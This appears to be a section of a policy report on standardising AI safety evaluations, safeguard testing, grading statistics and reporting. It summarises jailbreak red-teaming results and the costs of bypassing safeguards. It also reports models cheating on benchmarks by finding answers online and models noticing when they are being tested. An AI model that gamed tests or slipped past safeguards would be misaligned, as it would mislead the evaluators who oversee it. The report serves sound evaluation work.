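A shared evaluation suite could include basic tests of bias and privacy at modest cost, alongside the more expensive tests of catastrophic risk. Other kinds of disclosure could cover effects on employment. The suite should report each result separately, because in a combined safety score, unusual caution about medical advice could offset weak resistance to weapons requests.

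Even the narrowest suite needs to cover more languages. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) says that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, and that developers rarely do safety training in languages other than English. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language. Testers need both translated prompts and graders that can recognise a dangerous answer in each language.

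## Measuring mitigations

As the scam example showed, weaker safeguards can multiply the harm from an unchanged model. For each mitigation, a model report should therefore explain what the developer wants it to prevent, how well it works, how much it hinders people with legitimate requests, and how much risk remains.

Nobody can tell whether a mitigation has failed unless its purpose is stated. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that Anthropic lets Fable 5.1 look for security flaws in source code, which helps defenders, but blocks the same search in compiled programs, which is more often an attacker's method. A tester who gets Fable 5.1 to find a flaw in source code therefore hasn't bypassed a safeguard.

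### The quantities

| Quantity | What testers measure |
|---|---|
| Harmful help still given | How useful the answers to harmful requests are, from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model gives without safeguards) |
| Effort and skill | The hours, money and expertise someone needs to get that help |
| Wrongful refusals | The share of legitimate requests that the product declines |
| Detection rate | The share of harmful requests that a filter flags |
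| False-alarm rate | The share of harmless requests that a filter flags |
| Repair time | The time between finding a weakness and having a working fix |

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses the scale from 0 to 1. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An average on this scale can mislead. A model averages 0.1 if it gives a fully useful answer to one of ten harmful requests and refuses the rest, but also if it gives ten slightly useful answers that each score 0.1, which may not help an attacker at all. The report should give the number of requests that got substantial help.

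Nearly every safeguard fails eventually, so a pass rate can be interpreted only alongside the attacker's budget, the number of attempts allowed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) plots success against this budget. With a budget of *n* attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of working, the model passes 90% of the time against 10 attempts and 37% of the time against 100.

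Wrongful refusals should be reported alongside harmful help because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on harmful help. Anthropic reports both for two versions of its product. Through the programming interface, with no added instructions, Fable 5.1 gave harmful responses to 5.33% of harmful prompts and refused none of the legitimate ones. On the claude.ai website, Anthropic adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions. These instructions cut harmful responses to 0.47%, but the model also refused 0.34% of legitimate requests on sensitive subjects, or about one in 300. Anthropic grades strictly, and many of the failures were answers that discouraged drug use but included too much practical detail.

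### Why false alarms dominate

A filter can have excellent detection and false-alarm rates and still stop mostly innocent people. Suppose it catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly stops 0.5% of harmless ones, and 1 request in 10,000 is harmful. Out of a million requests:

- 100 are harmful, and the filter stops 99 of them.
- 999,900 are harmless, and the filter stops about 5,000 of them.

The filter therefore blocks about 50 harmless requests for each harmful one. If each request came from a different account and the developer closed every account that had a request blocked, about 98% of the closed accounts would belong to people who had done nothing wrong. Raising the detection rate to 100% would stop only one more harmful request, while halving the false-alarm rate would let through 2,500 more harmless ones.

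The result depends on how common harmful requests are. If 1 in 100 were harmful, as might be true of a specialised hacking tool, the same filter would stop about two harmful requests for each harmless one. Readers cannot work out the burden on users from the two rates alone, so developers should also publish an estimate of how much traffic is harmful, or at least the share of all real requests that the filter stops.

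A second check greatly reduces the number of harmless requests a system stops. Fable 5.1's safeguards screen all traffic with a low-compute probe of the model's internal activity, then send anything suspicious to a separate model for a closer look. Suppose a second check in our example confirms 99% of the harmful requests it receives and wrongly confirms 2% of the harmless ones. The whole system would then stop 98 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones.

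The effect of a false alarm also depends on how the flagged request is handled. On most of its interfaces, Anthropic passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the user gets a weaker answer instead of none. Evaluators could also use the older model as a baseline for describing the remaining risk. Anthropic found that the filters triggered consistently throughout its cyber capability tests, and concluded that Fable 5.1 gives users no more help with those tasks than Opus 4.8 does. But those tests consist of undisguised requests, and an attacker would try to hide what they wanted.

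### The UK principles and a real model report

The most developed guidance on measuring mitigations is the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025. It covers safeguards against misuse but not protection against theft of the model. The underlying paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, comes with a template of questions, and the institute wants the paper and template to help standardise how developers test safeguards. Anthropic's chapter on cybersecurity is a useful comparison because it is recent and unusually detailed.

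The institute asks developers to turn their policies into testable requirements. For example, "Users may not carry out cyberattacks" becomes "safeguards must prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks", preferably with a description of the attackers and any assumptions. Anthropic describes the forbidden activities well, but its cyber chapter doesn't specify the skill or funding of the attackers its safeguards must stop. Clymer and colleagues specify both for their hypothetical developer, whose safeguards must stop a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

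Developers should describe their safeguards, though they may withhold commercially sensitive details from some readers. The institute divides safeguards into system safeguards, which stop a user from getting harmful output; access safeguards, which keep dangerous users out; and maintenance safeguards, which keep the other two working. Anthropic covers all three. It has the probe and the second model, limits direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted users, and pays people to look for weaknesses so it can repair them.

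The institute wants third parties to produce some of the evidence or at least check it. Three outside companies tested Fable 5.1. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. 10a Labs ran over 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan asked the model 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones (useful for both attack and defence), and obtained useful information on two of the dual-use questions.

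Trajectory Labs' testers reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and decided that one was permitted work. Of the other ten sessions, six produced no working attack and four did, though none of the working attacks came from Fable 5.1 alone. A developer could honestly report 11, 10, 4 or no failures, depending on how it defined a failure, so a standard would have to fix the definition before testing began.

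Seventy-four hours is also not much time. It is about two working weeks, and Clymer and colleagues count something as a misuse attempt only if a novice spends more than two weeks on it. Anthropic's own test of its filters adds little to the comparison with earlier models because Fable 5.1's filters saturated it.

Safeguards that work at release may fail later, so the institute recommends regular retesting. Anthropic reran an automated attack test on four of its models with updated tasks, but its cyber chapter has no timetable for future tests or figure for repair time.

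To decide whether the evidence is enough, developers should combine it into a justification, show it to outsiders for criticism, and perhaps publish it with sensitive parts removed. Anthropic concludes that getting past its safeguards is "extremely difficult, though not impossible". It rates each known weakness by how much ability it gives an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how much effort an attack would still take, and how easily someone could find it. Anthropic had found no weakness of critical severity. The four ratings are a reasonable way to rank repairs, but they don't measure how much risk remains.

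### From testers' hours to remaining risk

The AI Security Institute acknowledged the gap in May 2025. Its *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* addresses which measures developers should use and what thresholds they should set for a given level of risk. It proposes following the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues, who first measure how much time safeguards add to an attack and then estimate how many attackers would give up.

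Suppose a harmful project takes a novice 20 weeks without the model and 8 weeks with a version that has no safeguards. With safeguards, the novice spends another 6 weeks finding a way around them, for a total of 14. Of the people who might try, 10 would persist for at least 8 weeks, 3 for at least 14 and 2 for at least 20. If everyone who persists long enough succeeds, there are 2 successes without the model, 10 with the unprotected model and 3 with the protected one. The safeguards therefore reduce the model's contribution from 8 extra successes to 1.

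The same numbers show why a model report should include repair time. If someone discovers a weakness that removes the 6-week delay, the expected total rises back towards 10. But a newcomer still needs 8 weeks, so a developer who repairs the weakness within a month will stop most newcomers. Clymer and colleagues also use a month, as an arbitrary placeholder, and require the developer to act before the forecast risk crosses its threshold.

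Some safeguards, such as account bans, need a separate test. If a developer kept closing testers' accounts, the testers would spend less time looking for weaknesses. Clymer and colleagues propose letting testers continue, telling them when they would have been banned, and adding the time needed to get a new account, which another team measures. A tester who needed 10 hours and would have lost four accounts, each taking two days to replace, would be recorded as taking 10 hours plus 8 days.

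This method's weak point is that nobody can observe how long would-be attackers will persist, so the estimates come from surveys of experts. Clymer and colleagues compensate by requiring cautious assumptions elsewhere, such as that testers are on average more competent than the novices they stand in for. They also assume that the model behaves the same in tests as in use, which is harder to defend now that models so often detect signs of a test. I still prefer a rough estimate with its assumptions stated to a list of test results with no link to harm.

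### Why these tests are the least standardised

Capability benchmarks become outdated as models improve. Safeguard tests also become outdated as attackers change their methods and developers train against the old ones. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of that difference is probably real improvement, but OpenAI explains in the system card that the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from programs told to defeat earlier GPT models, so the older models were always likely to do worse. To check that Astra hadn't just learned the familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from a program whose attacks it had not used in training.

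Results can change quickly between tests. Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute once needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a general way past a model's safeguards, but later needed several hours, an improvement of about 40 times, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025). The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, adds that every system tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass.

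It is also unclear what a developer should test. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so one safeguard score can't describe both. OpenAI runs its main jailbreak tests without the filters it uses in production, to check the model on its own. The results are useful to a company building its own product on the model, but they will understate the protection in ChatGPT. A report should give results for the model on its own and for each product as people use it.

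Users of downloadable models can run them without the developer's filters and can train them further, which may undo the models' refusals. Developers can instead remove dangerous material from the training data. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* reports in October 2026 that this worked for protein models but did not necessarily survive further training. Mitigations for a downloadable model are best measured by how much harmful help it gives after a capable tester has tried to remove its safeguards.

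A full description of a weakness would help attackers, but merely stating that the developer fixed it gives readers nothing to check. Software companies usually repair a flaw first and then publish it under a standard reference number. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox et al., 2025) proposes similar numbers for AI safety hazards and a running record of the flaws that developers have fixed. If each entry gave the dates when the flaw was reported and fixed, readers could calculate repair times without learning how the attack worked.

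Governments have so far made little progress on a common method for measuring mitigations. Even *Best Practice*, the July 2026 guide from their network of testing bodies (the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science), leaves safeguard testing, including automated refusal tests, out of scope.

### Standardising the procedure

Shared evaluations could standardise how testers work and what they report, while letting the attacks change. The rules would specify the product version, the attackers it must resist, the testers' time and access, and what counts as a failure. Testers would report the quantities in the table above, and would measure wrongful refusals and harmful help on the same version. This approach suits safeguards much better than a fixed set of prompts like AILuminate's, which can't show how long a chatbot would resist a determined attacker.

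A partial example of a shared evaluation already exists. In July 2026 the non-profit FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions. It estimated how much an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost at $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

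A gap that large is informative even if each estimate is wrong by a factor of several. No developer's own report could have shown it, since each company tests its own safeguards in its own way. But FAR.AI got comparable prices partly by using the same collection of attacks on every model, so its result is also evidence for shared test items. The prices apply to a low-effort attacker, and for some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold. The prices also don't account for wrongful refusals, so a developer could raise its model's price by making the model refuse legitimate requests.

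The main objection to standardising only the procedure is that testers differ in skill, so 74 hours of testing by one company may achieve as much as 148 hours by another. The simplest remedy is for one team to test every model, which evaluators placed inside laboratories could do if the companies agreed. Otherwise, each team could attack the same older model for comparison. If one team needs 2 hours to break the old model and 20 to break the new one, and another needs 4 and 40, both find the new model about ten times harder to break.

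The suite should keep a few fixed tests. OpenAI retests new models against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to check that old weaknesses haven't returned, and FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards similarly sets out attacks that other developers already know how to stop. Failing such a test is strong evidence of poor protection. Because passing is only weak evidence of good protection, a developer would still have to pay skilled people to look for new attacks and publish how long they spent looking.

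## Running tests so that results can be compared

Human attackers differ in skill, which makes their results hard to compare. Results from automated tests can also be hard to compare, even though software presents the questions and usually marks the answers. A benchmark leaves many decisions to the tester, and two testers who decide differently can get different scores from the same model. These decisions make up the test protocol, which covers the questions, prompts, tools, budgets, number of attempts and scoring.

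### Two guides

Two public guides deal with these decisions. NIST released the first draft of its guide, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. NIST's news list showed no final version in early December. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies, finished its own guide, based on the NIST draft, in July.

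| | NIST AI 800-2 | Network guide |
|---|---|---|
| Written for | Technical staff at developers, companies that use AI, and outside testers | Outside testers using existing benchmarks |
| AI agents | Covered | Left out, though many of the practices apply |
| Statistics and reporting | Covered | Asks for error bars, but leaves out how to interpret results |
| Safeguard and propensity tests | Focuses on capabilities, though many practices also apply to other properties | Left out |
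| Uplift studies | Left out | Left out |

The guides are therefore much more useful for measuring capabilities than risks or mitigations, though some of the gaps are closing. NIST now has a separate draft on uplift studies, and according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Network will pay particular attention to agents in its next guides.

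### Writing the protocol

An outside tester who wants to compare two models' knowledge of chemistry should first write down the objective, including who will use the result and what they will decide with it. AISI reports that France's evaluation institute recommends asking which results would change the next step. If none would, the tester can save the cost of the test. The Network also regards preregistration as best practice. Testers document and approve their experiments, and even a draft of the report, before they start work with the model, so they can't change the measure of success after seeing the results.

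The tester next chooses the items, which are the individual questions or tasks. To do this, the tester surveys existing benchmarks, reads some of their questions, and checks that they fit the objective and are neither too easy nor too hard. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*, automated benchmarks work best for structured tasks with checkable answers that stay the same over time. They therefore suit a question about the boiling point of ethanol better than one about the best way to teach chemistry.

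The tester then writes the prompt, which includes the instructions, any worked examples and the required answer format. The protocol should also fix the settings that affect how the model writes its answer, such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words. Even at a temperature of zero, the answers can vary, partly because of how the provider's computers group requests.

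Results can also depend on which company provides the model, since one provider may run a compressed version under the same name or allow it to read less text at once. The tester should record the provider and whether the model's safeguards were on.

Tools can change what a test measures. A calculator removes arithmetic mistakes from a chemistry test, while internet access may turn it into a test of searching. NIST examined logs from 40 Cybench cybersecurity tasks and found that GPT-5 had solved three using answers it found online. In one case, it downloaded a published walkthrough and submitted the hidden text printed there. OpenAI's o3 did something similar once, and none of the other models did. These counts are not rates, because the models had different numbers of attempts, but they show that a tool can raise some models' scores more than others'.

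Budgets limit the tokens, time and money a model may use. More reasoning generally improves performance, though the gain varies by subject. The Network cites research in which larger budgets led to higher success rates on cybersecurity tasks. A low score on a small budget is therefore weak evidence that a model can't do something. An unlimited budget is also a problem, because few customers would pay for it.

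Finally, the tester decides how many attempts each question gets and how to combine the results. The earlier model, which has a 40% chance of answering each question correctly, could get very different scores from the same five attempts, depending on how the tester combines them.

| Rule for five attempts | Expected score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| At least one is correct (pass@5) | 92 |
| Average share correct | 40 |
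| At least three are correct | 32 |
| All five are correct | 1 |

A regulator worried about misuse may care most about the top row, because an attacker can often try again. A hospital that wants to automate a task needs the bottom row.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that repeated runs should be a basic requirement, while the draft treats them mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers tested 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task. Agents often succeeded on one run and failed on another under identical conditions. Accuracy rose steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly, and a single run per task would have shown only the rise in accuracy.

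### Identical settings or the best settings

The hardest decision is whether to give every model the same prompt and settings or to tune them for each model. Identical settings prevent a tester from putting more work into one model than another, but tuning, the main part of elicitation, makes each model's results more likely to reflect what it can do.

Suppose the two chemistry models get these scores:

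| | Identical standard prompt | Prompt tuned for each model |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 75 |
| Model B | 65 | 68 |

A company that plans to use the standard prompt should prefer model B, but a regulator who wants to know how much a determined attacker could get out of each model should worry more about model A. A model report that gives only one of the two columns will mislead one of these readers, even though both columns are correct.

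The Network separates scoring answers from generating them. Testers should always score every model with the same criteria and grader, so that differences in scores reflect the answers rather than the marking. How strictly they standardise prompts and settings depends on the purpose of the test. They should hold both constant to find out whether a particular prompt works better for a particular model, but may have to prompt each model differently to find out what it is capable of.

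This is sensible, but keeping settings identical is less neutral than it sounds. Princeton University researchers found that rewording an instruction can change whether an agent succeeds, even when the meaning stays the same. The same agents often coped well with real technical faults, such as timeouts. Different wordings can also favour different models, so a tester who uses one wording for every model may be deciding which model scores best.

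peralice's small experiment on cheating compared Claude Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 with and without a line about a benchmark in the text they saw. Both models had the same text and settings in each comparison, but the gap between their cheating rates was 23 percentage points without the line and 46 points with it. The two comparisons give quite different impressions of how much the newer model had improved.

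A tester can account for the effect of prompt wording by trying several reasonable wordings on every model and reporting the range of scores. If model B beats model A with nine wordings out of ten, the choice of wording hardly matters. If each model wins with five, the tester shouldn't announce a winner.

Tuning prompts makes comparisons misleading when some models get more effort than others. A developer might spend three weeks improving the prompts for its own model and an afternoon on those for a rival's, then publish both scores as the best each model could do. Tuned scores also overstate how well a model will perform for ordinary users, because most of them won't test dozens of prompts before asking a question.

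The Network doesn't specify how much tuning is fair. For comparisons, a shared suite could fix the amount of tuning and let the settings differ. For example, every model might get 20 prompt variants, 40 hours of a tester's time and the same computing budget. Safety claims need a different limit, because developers following the EU Code must match the effort of a malicious user, who may spend far more than 40 hours. It would be simplest for each report to include one score with standard settings and another after a stated amount of tuning.

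### Tuning without inflating the score

Tuning can also raise a score by luck. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts on the same 50 questions, and the model's true success rate is 70% with every prompt. Each prompt's score will typically be off by about 6.5 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 82% on average, so reporting that score would overstate the model's ability by about 12 points. Real prompts tend to succeed on the same questions, which usually makes the overstatement smaller, but picking the best score still biases the result upwards.

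The Network calls tuning and scoring on the same questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It advises testers to divide the questions into three sets: two to five questions for early experiments, 70–80% for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. Nobody should look at the final set while tuning.

This protects against luck but makes the final score less precise. A benchmark with 198 questions would leave about 50 for the final score. At a score of 93%, the standard error (the typical error due to chance) would be 3.6 points, twice as large as with all 198. The Network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of questions matters more. On a small benchmark, testers would do better to tune on a different set of similar questions and save the whole benchmark for the final run.

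### Checking the grader

A simple program can mark multiple-choice answers. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the published method of the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, includes the pattern that the company's software uses to find the chosen letter. Written answers are harder to mark because there are many ways to express the same correct idea, so testers often use another language model to grade them with a rubric that describes what earns each mark. The grading model may misinterpret an answer, so the Network advises testers to check its marks against human judgement on a representative sample.

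Suppose an automated grader marks 2,000 answers and passes 80% of them. Experts then mark a random sample of 200 without seeing the grader's decisions.

| | Experts: correct | Experts: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: correct | 144 | 16 | 160 |
| Grader: wrong | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 152 | 48 | 200 |

The grader and the experts agree on 176 answers, or 88%. That sounds better than it is, because both pass most answers and would agree about 66% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

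kappa = (0.88 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656) = 0.65

A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement. A second group of experts should mark the same sample, because a grader can hardly be expected to agree with experts more than the experts agree with each other.

The direction of the mistakes matters even more for the final score. The grader passed 160 of the sampled answers and the experts passed 152, so the grader overstated the score by 4 points. The best estimate for all 2,000 answers is therefore 76%, not 80%. Prediction-powered inference, which the Network suggests, makes this kind of correction by combining the grader's marks on every answer with the experts' marks on the sample. The corrected score here has a standard error of about 2.5 points, compared with 3.0 for the experts' 200 marks alone.

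Using one grader for every model does not guarantee equal treatment. A grader might give higher scores to long answers, or to answers in the style of the model it was built from. If it scores model A 4 points too high and model B correctly, two equally good models will appear to be 4 points apart. Experts should therefore grade a sample with enough answers from each model to correct each score separately, without knowing which model wrote which answer.

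A grader can also work correctly but use a wrong answer key. Researchers at Princeton University found errors in the answer key of τ-bench, which tests agents on customer-service tasks. The errors especially distorted a measure of whether agents can tell when they will succeed, because an agent that was confident and right looked overconfident. Nearly every agent did better on this measure when the researchers used a checked subset of the tasks without the known errors.

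### Logging and failed runs

A failed run can produce the same score as a weak model. Suppose a model gets 120 of 200 questions right, refuses 30, and loses another 20 because a tool stops working. The scoring program reports 60%. The model got 80% of the 150 questions it properly attempted right, but that figure may be too high if the missing questions were harder than average. If the model could have answered all 50 missing questions correctly, its true score would be 85%.

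The tester should repair the tool and rerun the 20 questions. A product builder may reasonably count the refusals as failures, because a customer would get no answer, but a regulator shouldn't treat them as proof that the model lacks the knowledge. The report should give the number of refusals alongside the score so that both readers can use the result.

Testers can find such problems only if they keep full logs of the model's inputs, answers and tool use, along with the grader's decisions. The Network also recommends recording the model version, the provider, the version of the test code and every setting. It suggests starting with small runs and reading their transcripts before paying for a full run. Testers should label each log as a trial run or the final test so that nobody later mixes the two.

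| Sign in the logs or scores | Possible cause | What the tester can do |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that" | A refusal scored as a wrong answer | Count refusals separately |
| Tool errors or timeouts | A broken tool or connection | Repair it and rerun the affected questions |
| Correct answers marked wrong | The scoring program can't read the format | Fix the program and rescore every model |
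| Answers that stop halfway | The model reached its token limit | Raise the limit, or report that the budget ran out |
| Replies that miss the point | The model misread the instructions | Clarify them and rerun every model |
| A score far below other published results | A compressed or wrongly configured copy of the model | Check the settings and try another provider |
| A correct answer with no work behind it | The model found the answer online or in the test files | Remove access and rerun |
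| Remarks about being tested | The model may behave differently in real use | Report how often this happens |

Reading every transcript is impractical on a large test, so testers can search for common refusal phrases or use another model to look for cheating and other problems. If they use a model, they need to check its judgments against people's, as they did with the grader.

Logs can reveal failures that don't show up in the final score. Princeton University researchers used a language model to check τ-bench transcripts against a set of rules, and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models. A shop choosing an agent would want to know this, but couldn't have learned it from the accuracy figure alone.

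### Error bars and sample size

A test score is uncertain even when the test is run perfectly, because a different set of questions would have produced a slightly different score. According to Smith, NIST's draft calls for confidence intervals or standard errors.

GPQA Diamond, a popular set of graduate-level science questions, has 198 items. Suppose model A gets 93% of them right and model B gets 95%. If the questions are like a random sample from a larger pool, the standard error of each score is

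standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* is the number of questions. This gives 1.8 points for model A and 1.5 for model B. If different people had tested the models on separate sets of questions, the standard error of the gap would be

√(1.81² + 1.55²) = 2.4 points

The 2-point gap is smaller than its standard error. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −2.7 to +6.7 points, so the test hasn't shown which model is better.

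The tester can work out in advance how many questions would be enough. The usual aim is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of announcing one when the models are equal. The number of questions each model needs is then

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.93 × 0.07 + 0.95 × 0.05) / 0.02² ≈ 2,200

where 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% chance. Halving the gap to 1 point would roughly quadruple the number.

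Testers usually give both models the same questions, and they can reduce the number by comparing the answers question by question. Most questions tell them nothing about the difference, because both models get them right or both get them wrong. Suppose only model B is right on 3% of questions and only model A on 1%. The gap is still 2 points, but the luck of drawing an easy or hard set of questions now affects both models almost equally. The calculation becomes

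*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.03 + 0.01 − 0.02²) / 0.02² ≈ 780

Even a question-by-question comparison can't show that a 2-point gap on GPQA Diamond is more than chance. On 198 questions, the gap is four answers, with 188 correct for model B and 184 for model A. The evidence for model B is strongest if it correctly answered four questions that model A missed and missed none that model A got right. If the models were equally good, each of those four questions would be equally likely to favor either model. All four would favor the same model one time in eight (12.5%), well above the 5% limit. Without other evidence, this result doesn't justify presenting the gap as progress in a model report.

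Related questions make the uncertainty larger. Suppose the 198 questions came in 33 groups of six, each based on the same passage. A model that misunderstood a passage would probably miss several questions at once, so six questions would provide less information than six unrelated ones. If the correlation within groups were 0.3, the effective number of questions would be

198 / (1 + (6 − 1) × 0.3) ≈ 79

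Model A's standard error would rise from 1.8 to 2.9 points. Testers can account for this if the benchmark's files show which questions belong together.

Running each task several times makes an agent's score more precise only if its results vary between attempts. Two agents might both score 70% on 100 tasks, one by always passing the same 70 and the other by having a 70% chance of passing each task on each attempt. With five attempts per task, the standard error for the second agent falls from 4.6 percentage points to 2.0. For the first agent it stays at 4.6, because repeating the same tasks gives no further information about how that agent would do on new ones.

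The consistent agent's score on those exact 100 tasks has no such uncertainty, since it is 70% every time. In a separate report, AI 800-3, NIST distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from "generalized accuracy", which is accuracy on the wider set of questions that the benchmark represents. A developer checking whether an update broke anything may need only benchmark accuracy, but a claim that a model is good at chemistry requires generalized accuracy, which should usually have wider error bars.

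NIST estimates generalized accuracy with a statistical model that separates differences between questions from variation between attempts. It tested this method on 22 leading models and three benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, and found that the method often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. The method also estimates how difficult each question is. A supposedly easy question that the best models keep missing may have a mistake in its answer key.

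## Reporting a result so that others can use it

Many published results give only a model name, a benchmark name and a percentage, which isn't enough to repeat the test or put an error bar on the score.

### Five proposals for what to document

Between August 2025 and June 2026, researchers published five proposals to fill this gap. Two have nearly the same name, but each documents something different.

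*STREAM (ChemBio)* applies to how a developer's model report describes a single test of dangerous chemical or biological knowledge. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote it with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) reviewed 68 papers on evaluation reporting and designed a short card for reporting each model's evaluations. The card lists the languages and types of input tested, and gives the metric and prompting method beside every score. It also has space for safety results and outside risk assessments.

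A factsheet describes a test independently of the models evaluated on it. In *Eval Factsheets*, Bordes, Ross and colleagues (2025) provide 27 questions for test designers about who made the test, what it measures, where its data came from, how scoring works and how reliable it is. In their example factsheet for HumanEval, a programming benchmark, they warn that it has only 164 problems, all in Python, and that the prompt's format can change scores by about 10%.

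Every Eval Ever is a common data format for test runs. The EvalEval Coalition, a research community of more than 500 people, launched it in February 2026, according to the coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations*. Programs can convert the output of three widely used testing tools into this format, so nobody has to copy the results by hand.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), from the same coalition, describes a website that links each score to a record of the run, a description of the benchmark and facts about the model.

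| Proposal | What one record describes | Who fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM | One chemical or biological test in a model report | The developer, with help from outside testers |
| EvalCards | One model's results on many tests | The developer |
| Eval Factsheets | One test | The test's designers |
| Every Eval Ever | One run of a test | Whoever ran it or collected the result, usually with software |
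| Evaluation Cards | A score, linked to its run, test and model | Mostly software |

A developer could use all five, but they differ on whether a report should repeat details given elsewhere. Bordes and colleagues want model cards to link to a shared factsheet, so that people describe each test only once. McCaslin and colleagues give no credit for details in another document, so a developer that uses a published benchmark must include the benchmark's human baseline in the model report to get credit for it, even if the benchmark's paper already gives it.

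Repeating details is tedious, but leaving them out makes results hard to interpret, as Dhar and colleagues found when they tried to fill in cards for three models. For OLMo 2, an open model, they often had to look up the metrics in other papers, and the only safety result was an average over six datasets. Qwen3's developer said in its release blog that the model's training covered 119 languages but didn't clearly say which ones it had tested. For Gemini Flash 2.0, the researchers couldn't establish the metric or the prompting method for any of 13 benchmark scores. It seems reasonable for a model report to repeat the few details that change the meaning of a score, such as the number of questions and the human baseline, and to link to the rest.

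### Describing a test of dangerous knowledge

STREAM has 28 criteria, but normally at most 23 apply to any one test. Some are alternatives, because a test graded by people needs different details from one graded by a model.

| Category | Criteria | What the developer has to report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Who might misuse the model and how; which scores would show that the danger is present or absent; a sample question and answer |
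| Construction and grading | 9 | The number and format of questions; who wrote and checked the answers; who or what did the grading, and how well graders agreed |
| Elicitation | 3 | The model version; the safeguards in place and any attempts to get round them; prompts, tools and budgets |
| Model performance | 3 | The average or best score; its uncertainty and the number of runs; results under other conditions |
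| Baseline | 5 | Who took the test for comparison, under what conditions, and how they scored; or why nobody did, and what to compare with instead |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion; what would have changed it; expected improvements; how long staff had to consider the results before release; notable disagreements |

Each criterion has a minimum, worth half a point, and a higher level worth a full point. For uncertainty, the minimum is reporting a confidence interval or something similar, and a full point also requires reporting the number of runs.

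The second criterion on threat relevance is probably the most useful, because high and low scores are rarely equally strong evidence. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented test of laboratory troubleshooting on which novices score 60%. The test is easier than real laboratory work, so a model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert skill. A model that scores above 60% might have it and needs further testing. The developer in the example registered this rule with an outside body before the test.

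In another invented example, a model averages 47.3% with standard settings and scores 63.7% with better software around it, a larger budget and the best of five answers. Experts average 62%, so a report with only the first figure would put the model well below them.

STREAM covers only benchmarks. Reports on uplift studies and open-ended attacks by skilled testers need further details. STREAM also grades only the reporting, so a developer can get full marks for clearly reporting a bad test.

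### What three model reports left out

In October 2025, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who helped write STREAM, applied it to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which came out before the standard. Their paper, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, found that 16 of the 23 criteria were at least partly met by one or more of the reports, and that eight of those 16 were fully met by at least one. No report even partly met the remaining seven criteria.

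No single report did nearly as well as the three combined. For its best-documented test, the Opus 4 report at least partly met 11 of 23 criteria, and the Gemini report met 5 of 19. OpenAI's report met 11 of 20 for one test but only 8 of 22 for another. Developers could therefore improve a good deal just by copying each other. None of the three reports gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or the results that would have changed its conclusion.

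All three reports included a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory experiments. OpenAI used a format with one correct choice per question, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, which looks like no progress. SecureBio, which helped create the test, later ran both models in a harder format that requires selecting every correct choice, and o1 scored 35% while o3 scored 44%. OpenAI had disclosed its format, and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommended one, but readers had no warning that the easier format might not show an improvement.

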